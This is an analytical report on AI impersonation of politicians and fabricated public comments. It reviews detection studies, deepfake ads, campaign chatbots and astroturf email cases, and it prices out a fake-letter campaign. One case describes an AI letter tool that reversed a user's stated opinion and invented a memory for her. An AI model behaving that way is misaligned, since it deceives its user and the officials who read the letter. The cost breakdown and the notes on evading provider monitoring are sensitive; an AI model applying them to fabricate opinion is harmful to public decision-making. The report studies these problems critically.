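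The comparison also favoured the model. "The setting was a bit unfair," Steffen Herbold told 404 Media, because the panellists were speaking off the cuff in front of a television camera. Live speech looks untidy when transcribed. The researchers ruled out length and spelling errors as explanations for the higher authenticity ratings, but they could not rule out every effect of the design. A fairer test would compare the model's text with text that a politician had also prepared, such as a newspaper article or a press release.

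Only half of the speakers in the study were politicians. The rest included business people, journalists, doctors and writers, and the main results average over all of them. A voter may know well how the prime minister talks but not how the head of a retail chain does. The study is therefore good evidence that people will accept an imitation of someone they have seen on television, but weaker evidence that they will accept one of a party leader.

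The imitations had a recognisable style. They used phrases such as "I think" far less often than the panellists did, turned more verbs into nouns, and often repeated every significant word of the question. Participants didn't judge the imitations less favourably for this, although a classifier that Herbold and colleagues tried could separate them from real answers with 89% accuracy. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) found a similar contrast with shorter texts. Programs easily distinguished real tweets by Donald Trump and Barack Obama from imitations by three commercial models, even with only eight measures of each text.

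### Readers who know there are fakes

Participants in the *Question Time* experiment had no reason to suspect a machine, whereas those in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) were told that half the speeches were fabricated. The researchers presented 501 people with 32 short speeches attributed to Trump and Joe Biden, and varied whether they got a transcript, an audio recording or a video.

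With only a transcript, participants were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 64% with silent video, 81% with audio and 86% with video and sound. When Groh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 41,313 people who had found it online, accuracy with transcripts was 43%, worse than chance. The researchers conclude that people rely more on how a politician says something than on what is said. Even a suspicious reader therefore has very little in a text to help them detect an imitation.

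The advantage of hearing the voice is already shrinking. In the first experiment, voice actors supplied the fake audio. When Groh and colleagues used 2023 speech software instead, accuracy on the fabricated videos fell to 72%, and voice cloning has improved since then.

Small models can fool readers of plain text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not distinguish news written by six language models from news written by people. They rated the output of open-weight models with 7 billion parameters no differently from that of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The study tested news rather than political speech, so it doesn't show that a small model can imitate a particular person.

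A conversation is a harder test than a single statement, because the other person can ask questions. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people hold three-minute chats with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The imitated people were private individuals, and the models had access to memories drawn from their message histories. The best prompted model passed as the real person in 25% of chats, and an 8-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the person's messages passed in 44%. Participants recognised the real person as real only 71% of the time. They could spot prompted models because the messages were too polished and enthusiastic, and fine-tuned models because they sometimes changed the subject for no reason.

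In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) let each judge talk to the real person and the impostor at once. They built a system that imitated one of the authors, using prompts and a search through ten years of the author's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also impersonating the author, and the judges picked the system seven times. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

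Voters, unlike friends, know a politician mainly from speeches and the news. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another experiment in which models failed to fool a person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. A politician's public manner is also easier to learn than a friend's private one, because so much of it is on the record. A fine-tuned model could probably keep up a conversation as a politician with most voters, though none of these experiments tested exactly that.

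### Chatbots that speak for candidates with permission

Some politicians now pay for chatbots that imitate them. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes American companies that train chatbots to sound like candidates and exchange text messages with voters. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, says a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the bot takes over if the recipient replies. Tom Carroll, who runs the company Convos, says its bots respond within 30 seconds, in any language.

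KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos trains its models entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points. That might mean fine-tuning or only retrieval from those texts, since people who sell chatbots often use "train" for both. A voter would probably not notice the difference, but retrieval makes it easier to keep a bot consistent with the candidate's current positions.

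Many people talk to these bots, though they are a small share of those who receive the texts. In the 2026 race for a seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a political action committee hired Convos to message more than 1 million voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, who won easily. The messages led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every hundred voters contacted. Vector Political, another company, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It also said that 5–10% of people reply, which would suggest many more than 30,000 replies, so it presumably counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. One of its partners said that some people talk to the bot for hours.

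Few recipients would believe that a Senate candidate is texting them personally. They are more likely to mistake the software for a campaign volunteer, and Carroll calls his product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". No one seems to have published data on how many recipients realise they are talking to software.

Disclosure rules vary by state. Campaigns in California and North Dakota have to disclose in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may soon have its own rule. Carroll told KSL that this kind of outreach will only work if campaigns are open about using AI. But the companies told Javaid that their clients are reluctant to go public, partly because nobody knows how voters will react. One hint is that more than 85% of participants in the *Question Time* survey thought any use of AI in public debates has to be made explicit.

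Josh Justice, whose company Peerly sells conventional political texting, considers it unethical to have generative AI communicate with voters. He says a disclaimer would help a lot but would defeat the purpose of texting them. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a progressive texting company, warns that recipients can lead a chatbot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Both have a commercial interest in criticizing the chatbots, but the companies selling them can't easily dismiss Rifkin's practical objection. It is more awkward for a candidate to disown a bot that the campaign paid for than to disown an impostor's words.

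### Documented impersonations

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on January 23, 2024, thousands of voters heard what sounded like President Biden's voice on the phone. According to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, the voice used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". Prosecutors alleged that it also suggested that people who voted in the primary would not be able to vote in November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to arranging the calls. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a jury acquitted him of all charges in 2025, but that he also received a $6 million federal fine.

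That case relied on a cloned voice, and every recipient heard the same recording. The script was short and used a Biden catchphrase familiar to anyone who followed politics, and there is no sign that a fine-tuned text model wrote it. Nobody seems to have established how many people were deceived, and the number of calls is a poor guide.

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and posed as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the department's warning to its diplomats. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one target a text message inviting them to continue the conversation.

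This impersonation used both voice and text. The cable quoted in Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) mentions "AI-generated text and voice messages", so a language model may have written some of the wording. Nobody has publicly identified the model or reported that it was fine-tuned on Rubio's writing, and a model would hardly need fine-tuning to write an invitation to chat. The display name and the voice probably mattered more than the wording. Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages had fooled any of the recipients, but foreign ministers can check more easily than most people, because they can call the State Department.

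The disputes of autumn 2026 mostly concern video, and the people responsible acted openly. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reports that Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video in August in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, says she wants to take advantage of as much corruption as possible. Cooke had never said this, and at the end of September her lawyers sent Van Orden a letter demanding that he stop. He replied publicly with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

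Texas Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick ran an ad that showed his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt that said "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September. Patrick's campaign removed the ad, and a spokesperson called it "obvious parody". If the ad deceived anyone, it did so through the picture, since the joke depended on a single word.

The ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, are harder to classify because they mix real and invented material. In March 2026 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video that used an AI-generated face and voice to show him reading his own past social media posts. KSL reported that the ad had no AI disclosure, but The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, apparently describing the same video, mentions an "AI-generated"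 label in an easy-to-miss font. If KSL's reporter missed the label, many viewers probably did too.

Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later used a realistic ad that mixed real statements with inaccurate ones, according to Walker. This may be the more effective method, because a viewer who checks one quotation and finds it genuine has some reason to trust the next. A conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, published a video ad that made no attempt at realism, showing Talarico in a dress and singing about transgender children in a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that it had millions of views. Presumably almost nobody thought that Talarico had sung it, but a viewer could still come away with a false idea of his policies. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that such ads can work even on people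 who know they are fake.

No fine-tuned text model is known to have been used in any of these ads. Their makers had little need for one, because anybody can write a damaging sentence for an opponent, and the video makes it seem as if the opponent said it. Van Orden's script for Cooke doesn't even sound like a real candidate, because it has her say she is in favour of corruption.

A model that has learned a politician's manner is more useful when it has to answer questions. Something close to this happened in the 2024 campaign. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* recounts that two long-shot challengers debated an AI avatar of Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, after he declined to take part. The debate was a publicity stunt to draw attention to his refusal. An impostor who did the same thing by text message, with one voter at a time, would be much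 harder to notice than a robocall to thousands of homes, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

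## How constituent opinion is fabricated

Fabricating constituent opinion takes many convincing voices, while impersonating a politician takes one. Each message must read as if a person with a stake in the issue wrote it. It must also carry the name of someone the official will count, usually a resident of the district, and arrive through a channel that accepts it, such as a public inbox or a comment form.

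A language model can write the messages and invent names to sign them, but it can't supply real residents to match those names. An AI agent, a model that can operate other software, may be able to fill in a comment form, but the agency decides what the form will accept. In 2017, even crude messages got into the net neutrality docket because the submission process was so open.

### A believable message

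Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, tested whether a small model could take part in political arguments on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums. They collected comments and replies from 16 forums, including r/Republican, r/europe and r/conspiracy. They used an adapter to train Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from 2023 with 7 billion weights, to write the reply to a given comment.

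The researchers compared the original model with the fine-tuned one, each with and without a prompt. The prompt gave the post's title and the forum's name, and asked for an engaging reply in the style of a Reddit user. Without the prompt, the model saw only the comment. Sixteen people then rated five replies to each of ten comments, without knowing that four of the five were machine-generated.

Replies from the fine-tuned model with a prompt seemed the most human, averaging 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.71 for real replies. The original model with a prompt wrote the most provocative replies, which scored 4.03 on a similar scale, so a prompt was enough to make the model inflammatory without fine-tuning.

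With so few raters and comments, a difference of 0.16 could easily be chance, and Pazzaglia and colleagues report no significance test, so the result is better read as a tie. The experiment would also be hard to repeat, because the paper describes the training in two incompatible ways. It reports one graphics processor and three passes through the data in one place, and eight processors and two passes in another. It also lists the model's total size as 43.54 billion parameters, about six times the real figure.

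Reddit users don't have to give a real name or live in a particular district, so the experiment tests only the message. A letter to an official may be easier to fake in one respect, because officials expect many letters to be form letters. A model can make such a letter more persuasive by adding personal detail. CiviClick, an American company that sells software for advocacy campaigns, says its platform asks people how an issue affects them and tailors an email to their answers, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). Such an email is honest if the answers are real and the person approves it.

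### A name the official will count

In July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving emails that supported expanding the Transco gas pipeline. Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports that Commissioner Dan Besse counted between 1,000 and 1,500 of them. They were nearly identical, and one came from the address sexdemon@mocospace.com. Besse and the board's chairman, Don Martin, wrote back to some of the constituents named as senders. They replied that they hadn't sent anything, and some had never heard of Transco.

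Williams, the company that operates the pipeline, insisted that local residents had sent every message themselves from a web page where they could check the draft first. But Mike Atchie, its representative at a public meeting, gave the commissioners a different account. He said the senders had opted in, and when Besse asked whether they had agreed to this particular message, he answered that they did so "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". That sounds as if some people had once agreed to support reliable energy in general, and somebody later treated this as permission to write about a pipeline.

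Besse and Martin could ask the people named on the emails, but the answers need careful interpretation. A Williams spokesperson suggested that people might forget submitting a letter. That is possible, but it doesn't explain Atchie's answer.

CiviClick's software delivered the emails. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Soraghan that the company was only "a conduit" and that a third party, which he wouldn't name, had used the platform on behalf of Williams. When the work is divided this way and an official asks who obtained the consent, each company can say that another was responsible.

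Language models are of little use at this stage, but other kinds of AI may help. CiviClick also uses AI to predict how likely a person is to respond to a campaign. This makes it cheaper to find willing supporters, which gives campaigns a good reason not to fabricate them.

### A channel that accepts it

Constituent opinion is easiest to fabricate by email, because anyone can send a message of any length under any name. The Forsyth County emails came in at all hours, including 3 a.m., which was one reason Besse doubted that individual residents were sending them.

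Officials can restrict how people contact them. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over failed requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026. Appellants now have to use a form on the website or the post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal messages in which staff complained about long AI-written appeals and hoped the form's word limit would help. One official pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form.

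Those appeals apparently came from real people, and the office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of automated ones. Its €50 fee is probably a stronger barrier to mass fabrication than the form. At that price, 20,000 appeals would cost €1 million. A fee would be much harder to defend for public comments, since it would also keep out people who can't afford it.

Real people with sincere opinions can also flood an open channel. Until May 2026, the City of Sydney had never received more than 800 submissions on a development application. Then the operators of a go-kart track whose lease was under threat appealed for help on social media, and their supporters sent 3,682 submissions with the aid of AI. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) puts the total at 345,000 words, or 45 days of reading for the council's staff. The submissions averaged only about 94 words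 each, and there is no sign that the supporters were invented.

### The South Coast comments

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules meant to move homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that heat pumps would have had to make up 30% of manufacturers' heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

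These rules attracted more than 20,000 emails in opposition, while an item on the board's agenda normally attracts fewer than ten comments. On June 6, 2025, the board rejected the rules seven to five and returned them to a committee.

The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, and the district's staff confirmed it. The newspaper's story appeared in February 2026 and was republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The campaign's organiser, public affairs consultant Matt Klink, had already boasted about it in August 2025, in a sponsored article in a trade magazine, where he said the platform "made the ultimate difference". Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

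Clevinger told the same magazine that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. That would mean roughly one message for every 25 people contacted, a plausible response rate among people who had already shown an interest in some cause, so the number of emails does not prove fraud.

But the emails worried the district's staff. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several bore different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address. The shared address is weaker evidence of fabrication than it looks, since advocacy software might well send mail from one address for people who had agreed to it.

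The district then wrote to 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised their comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, later reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing a comment.

Nine answers, seven of them denials, are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments lacked consent. People puzzled to hear about a letter they never wrote may also be more likely to reply than people who remember sending one. The district declined to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

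It is also unclear how much of the text AI wrote, if any. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent, and Clevinger told Takemura that the company did not use its AI tools in this campaign, though it offers them to clients. GovTech calls the comments AI-generated in its headline but concedes in the article that nobody knows how the campaign used AI. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club is highly skeptical of Clevinger's denial. Plummer may be right, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

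CiviClick may not have been the only supplier. A coalition that supported the rules says political firms submitted most of the comments in bulk, and it names Swing Strategies of Sacramento alongside CiviClick. The coalition has put the comments into a searchable database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, so that residents can look for their own names.

The margin was two votes, so the emails could have decided the outcome, and people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But the board was under plenty of other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to Klink, and the local US Attorney had warned that he would go to court to challenge any penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

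In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, 2026). Twenty-two state and local elected officials made the same request in March and extended it to three more district attorneys. Takemura found in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor seems to have announced one since.

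In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* (June 2026), a district spokesperson said that the submissions looked suspect after an internal review of their language patterns and metadata (the technical records attached to each email). The review did not establish that AI wrote them. The district was considering a system that would require every commenter to prove they are human.

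Planning Magazine also describes a bill, SB 1159, that State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February. It would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments and clarify that a "member of the public" can't be a machine. The bill probably wouldn't have helped the South Coast board, because every email had a human name on it, and a year later the district still couldn't say whether a machine had written any of them. An agency that ignored AI-written text would also throw out letters from real constituents who had used a chatbot for help.

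### The Bay Area emails

A much smaller campaign near San Francisco left clearer evidence of missing consent. In 2023, the Bay Area Air District adopted a rule that will phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. While its board was considering changes to the rule, members received emails that complained about the cost to homeowners and called for more economic analysis. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 of the emails came from Speak4, a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Speak4 advertises its use of AI.

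*'This was forged'*, published in the San Francisco Chronicle in March 2026, reported that residents had disowned the emails. The newspaper confirmed that at least ten were sent without the named person's consent, according to a Sierra Club statement that CleanTechnica published as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. One of the ten people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called the email a forgery and an invasion of privacy. If there were 85 emails in total, more than one in nine was sent without consent, and the share could be higher because the rest may not all be genuine. There is no comparable minimum for the South Coast, where three or even seven denials are a tiny fraction of 20,000.

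As in the South Coast case, nobody has shown that AI wrote these 85 emails, and a person could have written them all in an afternoon. Speak4's advertising only shows what its software can do, and the residents complained about the use of their names.

Green found that Chevron, which owns a refinery in the area, gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. When asked, the Council did not say what the money was for. The Council was campaigning against the rule at the time, so Chevron may well have been supporting that campaign. But the San Francisco Chronicle had exposed the emails in March, before the quarter began, so the payment isn't evidence that Chevron funded the emails.

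In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Evergreen Action, which campaigns for such rules, welcomed the board's May 13 decision to "move forward" in *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026). The Council's side had also claimed the staff's recommendation as a victory.

Supporters of the rule also organise letters. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, invites people to write to the district through *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules*.

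Suspicions about fake comments extend beyond California. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several parts of the United States have received floods of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. Confirming that the comments are fake would require asking the people named on them whether they submitted them.

### A letter that reversed its sender's opinion

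In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities sent text messages to Californians about Paramount's attempt to take over Warner Bros. Discovery. Bonta and 11 other attorneys general had sued to stop the merger. The texts warned that Paramount might leave the state and take thousands of jobs with it unless Bonta settled. The group's website offered to help people write to him and suggested that they describe a time they had lost a job or struggled for money.

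Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposes the merger, tried the tool on August 20. *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (Antell, 2026) describes what happened and reproduces the screenshots. She typed one sentence thanking Bonta for working to block the merger and save media jobs. Moments later, a draft appeared in her own email account, ready to send, with her name, address and ZIP code at the bottom. It urged Bonta to "drop your opposition" and included a memory she had never mentioned, of a time when finding steady work had felt impossible.

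The software came from Influent, a company whose founder, Tanner Kelly, also co-founded the group. Kelly calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. He also says the campaign is independent of Paramount, but he has declined to say who pays for it.

This is one person's experience, and Antell was not a typical user. Someone who agreed with the campaign and described a real layoff might have received a fair summary of what happened. Kelly's defenders would also point out that users can read the draft before they send it. Still, a tool that was only helping people express themselves would not have turned Antell's sentence into its opposite. It looks as if somebody fixed the conclusion in advance and used the model to produce a personal story that supported it.

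In the other cases the names were in doubt, but if Antell had sent this draft without reading it, the email would have come from a real Californian's own account, and she would have confirmed sending it if asked. Only the opinion and the memory in the draft were fabricated, and a language model can supply both. Nobody has published figures on how many people used the tool or how many of them changed the draft.

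### Fabricated poll respondents

Fake respondents can be counted in online polls, even though polls are supposed to be a safer guide to public opinion than letters because the pollster chooses whom to ask. Many online polls rely on panels of people who volunteer to answer surveys for small payments, and someone can join a panel under a false identity. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, showed in a 2025 paper that a language model can answer as an invented person, keep its answers consistent with that person's background and pass most of the checks meant to catch bots. The paper does not show that anyone has used this method to distort a real poll.

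Skewing a poll takes far fewer fake responses than skewing a comment docket. Suppose a poll on a question that divides the public evenly gets 1,000 responses. If 20 of them are fabricated and all take the same side, that side appears to lead by two points, 51% to 49%. Polls that draw their samples from lists of postal addresses are much better protected, because the pollster chooses whom to survey and impostors can't volunteer.

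## What imitation and fabrication cost

An organiser who fabricates public support pays for several different things, and a language model makes only one of them much cheaper. A simple formula separates them:

Total cost = fixed cost of the model + number of messages × (text + name + delivery) + expected legal and reputational cost

The organiser pays the fixed cost of preparing a model once, however many messages follow. Each message then needs text, a name that the official will count, and delivery to an inbox or a comment docket. The expected cost of exposure is the harm it would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. If a campaign has a one in twenty chance of a $1 million fine, its expected legal cost is $50,000.

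Someone who imitates a politician needs only one name, which is already public. The fixed cost and the legal risk therefore make up a larger share of the impersonator's total cost.

### Training the model

Dawkins and colleagues recorded the time and money they spent on fine-tuning. They trained each of four models twice, once on 800 posts from X and once on 2,000.

| Model | 800 posts | 2,000 posts |
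|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 10 minutes, $0.03 | 25 minutes, $0.07 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 42 minutes, $0.12 | 108 minutes, $0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49 minutes, $0.74 | 38 minutes, $3.13 |
| GPT-4o | 184 minutes, $6.13 | 79 minutes, $26.11 |

The Llama models are open-weight, and the researchers trained adapters for them on a rented graphics processor that cost about 15 cents an hour. OpenAI trained the GPT models on its own computers and charged by the token, a word or part of a word. At $25 per million tokens, $26.11 paid for about 1.04 million tokens, or 2,000 examples of roughly 100 tokens each, used five times in training. The larger GPT jobs finished sooner than the smaller ones, probably because of the queue at OpenAI.

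These figures leave out labour. Collecting the text, cleaning it and testing the result could easily take a programmer a week, which would cost $2,000 at $50 an hour.

A party-voice simulator may also need far more text than 2,000 posts. The British speeches that Koniaris and colleagues used contain about 100 million words, or 135 million tokens. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training an open 8-billion-weight model on a hosted service, so one pass through all the speeches would cost about $60. Huynh, who writes for a computing vendor, estimates that for small models the service costs two to four times as much as renting processors directly.

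The most expensive option in the table will soon be unavailable. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027. GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions shut down eight days later. This will hardly affect the cost of imitation, because anyone can still train an open-weight model, and companies still sell help with the training. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, advertises training for the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

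### Twenty thousand letters

Suppose an organiser wants 20,000 letters, roughly the number of emails the South Coast board received. If each letter is about 200 words, or 270 tokens, the model writes 5.4 million tokens, which cost $54 at $10 per million. People who took ten minutes over each letter would need 3,333 hours, which would cost about $66,700 at $20 an hour.

If the name and delivery add 50 cents per message, they cost $10,000 in total, whoever writes them. That is 13% of the cost of the messages with human writers and more than 99% with a model.

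The assumed $10 is what OpenAI charges for its everyday model, according to *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai. The site's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's stronger model at $40. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, and *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists an open-weight model from NVIDIA at between 10 and 20 cents, depending on the company that runs it.

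Companies also charge, at a lower rate, for the text a customer sends to the model. The last column of this table adds 500 tokens of instructions for every letter.

| Model | Price per million tokens written | 20,000 letters | Letters and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $216 | $296 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $54 | $74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $2.70 | $3.70 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | $0.10 to $0.20 | $0.52 to $1.08 | $0.72 to $1.78 |

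A customer who can wait up to eight hours pays 40% less for the OpenAI models, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. But customers also pay for the extra tokens that models produce when they reason before answering, so a real bill could be several times higher. Neither adjustment matters much to the campaign, because even at ten times the Sol figure, the letters and instructions would cost $740, compared with $10,000 for names and delivery.

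### Reading the drafts

The $54 buys letters that nobody has read. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, examined the more cautious arrangement, in which a model drafts social media posts and a person approves or rejects each one. In Musser's model, the cost works out as follows:

Cost per usable message = (cost of reviewing a draft + cost of generating it) / share of drafts that are usable

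If a reviewer on $20 an hour spends two minutes on each draft letter, reviewing it costs 67 cents and generating it costs about a quarter of a cent. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable letter costs 89 cents. The 20,000 letters then cost about $17,850, which is far less than human writers would charge but more than the names and delivery cost.

Musser estimated the cost of human writing from reports about Russian propaganda outfits, which paid between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. The estimate averaged 44 cents a post. Nobody knew how much faster people could review posts than write them, so Musser tried values from two to ten times as fast. On average, a model became worth using once about a quarter of its drafts were usable. A highly reliable model saved about 70%, and most of the remaining cost was the reviewers' pay.

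Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still want a person to check the posts. GPT-4 then cost $60 per million tokens, so generating the 20,000 letters would have cost $324. The fall in price since then saves an organiser a few hundred dollars at most. Better models could save much more by reducing the need for review, although that depends on how much an organiser minds mistakes.

An organiser could also read a few hundred letters and send the rest unread. Apparently nobody checked the South Coast email that thanked an official for opposing his own agency's rule.

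### Names, delivery and fines

The 50 cents for a name and delivery is an assumption, but the net neutrality campaign provides a rough check. Axios reported that Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments, which works out to 49 cents each. WNKY's *NY AG* adds that half a million fake letters also went to Congress. If the same money covered those, each message cost about 47 cents. Little of the money can have gone to writing, because so many comments in the docket repeated one another.

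Musser's 44 cents is a similar figure for a different thing, since it pays for the text alone.

The campaign also paid more than it cost to fabricate a name, because Broadband for America was paying for real consent and its lead generators faked it. According to BuzzFeed News, the advertising firm that used hacked records had also faked almost all the consent in at least three other campaigns. An organiser who set out to use stolen names might therefore pay much less than 50 cents. But even at 5 cents a message, names and delivery for 20,000 letters would cost $1,000, more than 18 times the cost of the text.

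Real residents of one small district could cost more, because a national list contains few of them.

Past fines give some idea of the expected legal cost. Three of the firms settled with New York's attorney general, and BuzzFeed News reports that they were responsible for some 5.4 million comments. They paid $4.4 million, or about 81 cents a comment, which is more than Broadband for America had paid per comment. At that rate, the fine for 20,000 letters would be $16,200. An organiser who put the chance of being fined at one in ten would expect to pay $1,620, still far more than the cost of the text.

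An organiser's share of that risk depends on who gets caught. Fortune (2021) reports that the broadband companies had not broken New York law, because there was no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud, and that only their contractors paid fines. A funder who hires several layers of subcontractors may therefore expect almost no legal penalty, which weakens the law as a deterrent.

Damage to reputation is harder to estimate, and some organisers don't seem to fear it. The consultant behind the South Coast campaign boasted about the campaign in a trade magazine, but presented it as successful advocacy rather than as a fabrication.

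### What fine-tuning adds to a prompt

Prompting a commercial model has almost no fixed cost, so an organiser needs a reason to spend even a few dollars on training. For social media, Dawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning made posts more like human ones and much harder to detect. Posts from a prompted GPT-4o averaged about 210 characters, compared with 140 for human posts, and had nearly ten times as many emojis. After fine-tuning, the average length fell to 150 characters and most other differences in style became negligible. Fine-tuning also restored swearing to about the human rate.

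A polished letter to a legislator, unlike the previous case, would not look odd for having no swearing. Constituents often write formally, and some use chatbots to express their own views. Prompting a model is probably enough to fake most of these letters, though the Canadian study did not test them. Imitating a particular party is harder, and the evidence favours fine-tuning for that, at least for smaller models.

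Prompted models sometimes refused to write posts on controversial topics, though they refused less often after fine-tuning. The company behind a commercial model may also notice the abuse and close the account. Musser estimated that each time this happens, regaining access takes between half an hour and two hours of work and costs $6.84 on average. If the company caught one draft in ten, the propagandist would do better to go back to human writers.

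That calculation assumes the propagandist has no other model to use. If an open-weight model works 90% as well, Musser found that even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents each, because beyond that point the propagandist would switch. Monitoring is therefore a weak way to make text expensive, though it is more useful to the public if it also exposes the campaign.

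Fine-tuning can raise the running costs a little. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, a fine-tuned GPT-4o costs $15 per million tokens written, compared with $10 for the ordinary version. The difference for the 20,000 letters is $27.

### Whether text was ever the bottleneck

Some researchers have doubted that language models would help propagandists much, because propaganda was already cheap to write. Musser disagrees about the savings but concedes in a footnote that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. The net neutrality docket supports the doubters, since HuffPost reports that one student filed 7.7 million comments without a language model. When a campaign can reuse the same few paragraphs in every message, the text costs almost nothing, and a language model can't make it much cheaper.

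The opposing argument is that reusing text gets campaigns caught. Farrell and Schneier point out in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected the 2017 fraud because it was relatively crude, and they warn that AI can generate comments at scale that seem genuine. Musser notes in another footnote that human propagandists copy and paste to save time, and that copied text is a key sign of a coordinated campaign. A model therefore improves a campaign's quality in a way that comparing costs per post doesn't measure.

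I think these positions are compatible once volume and variety are priced separately.

 

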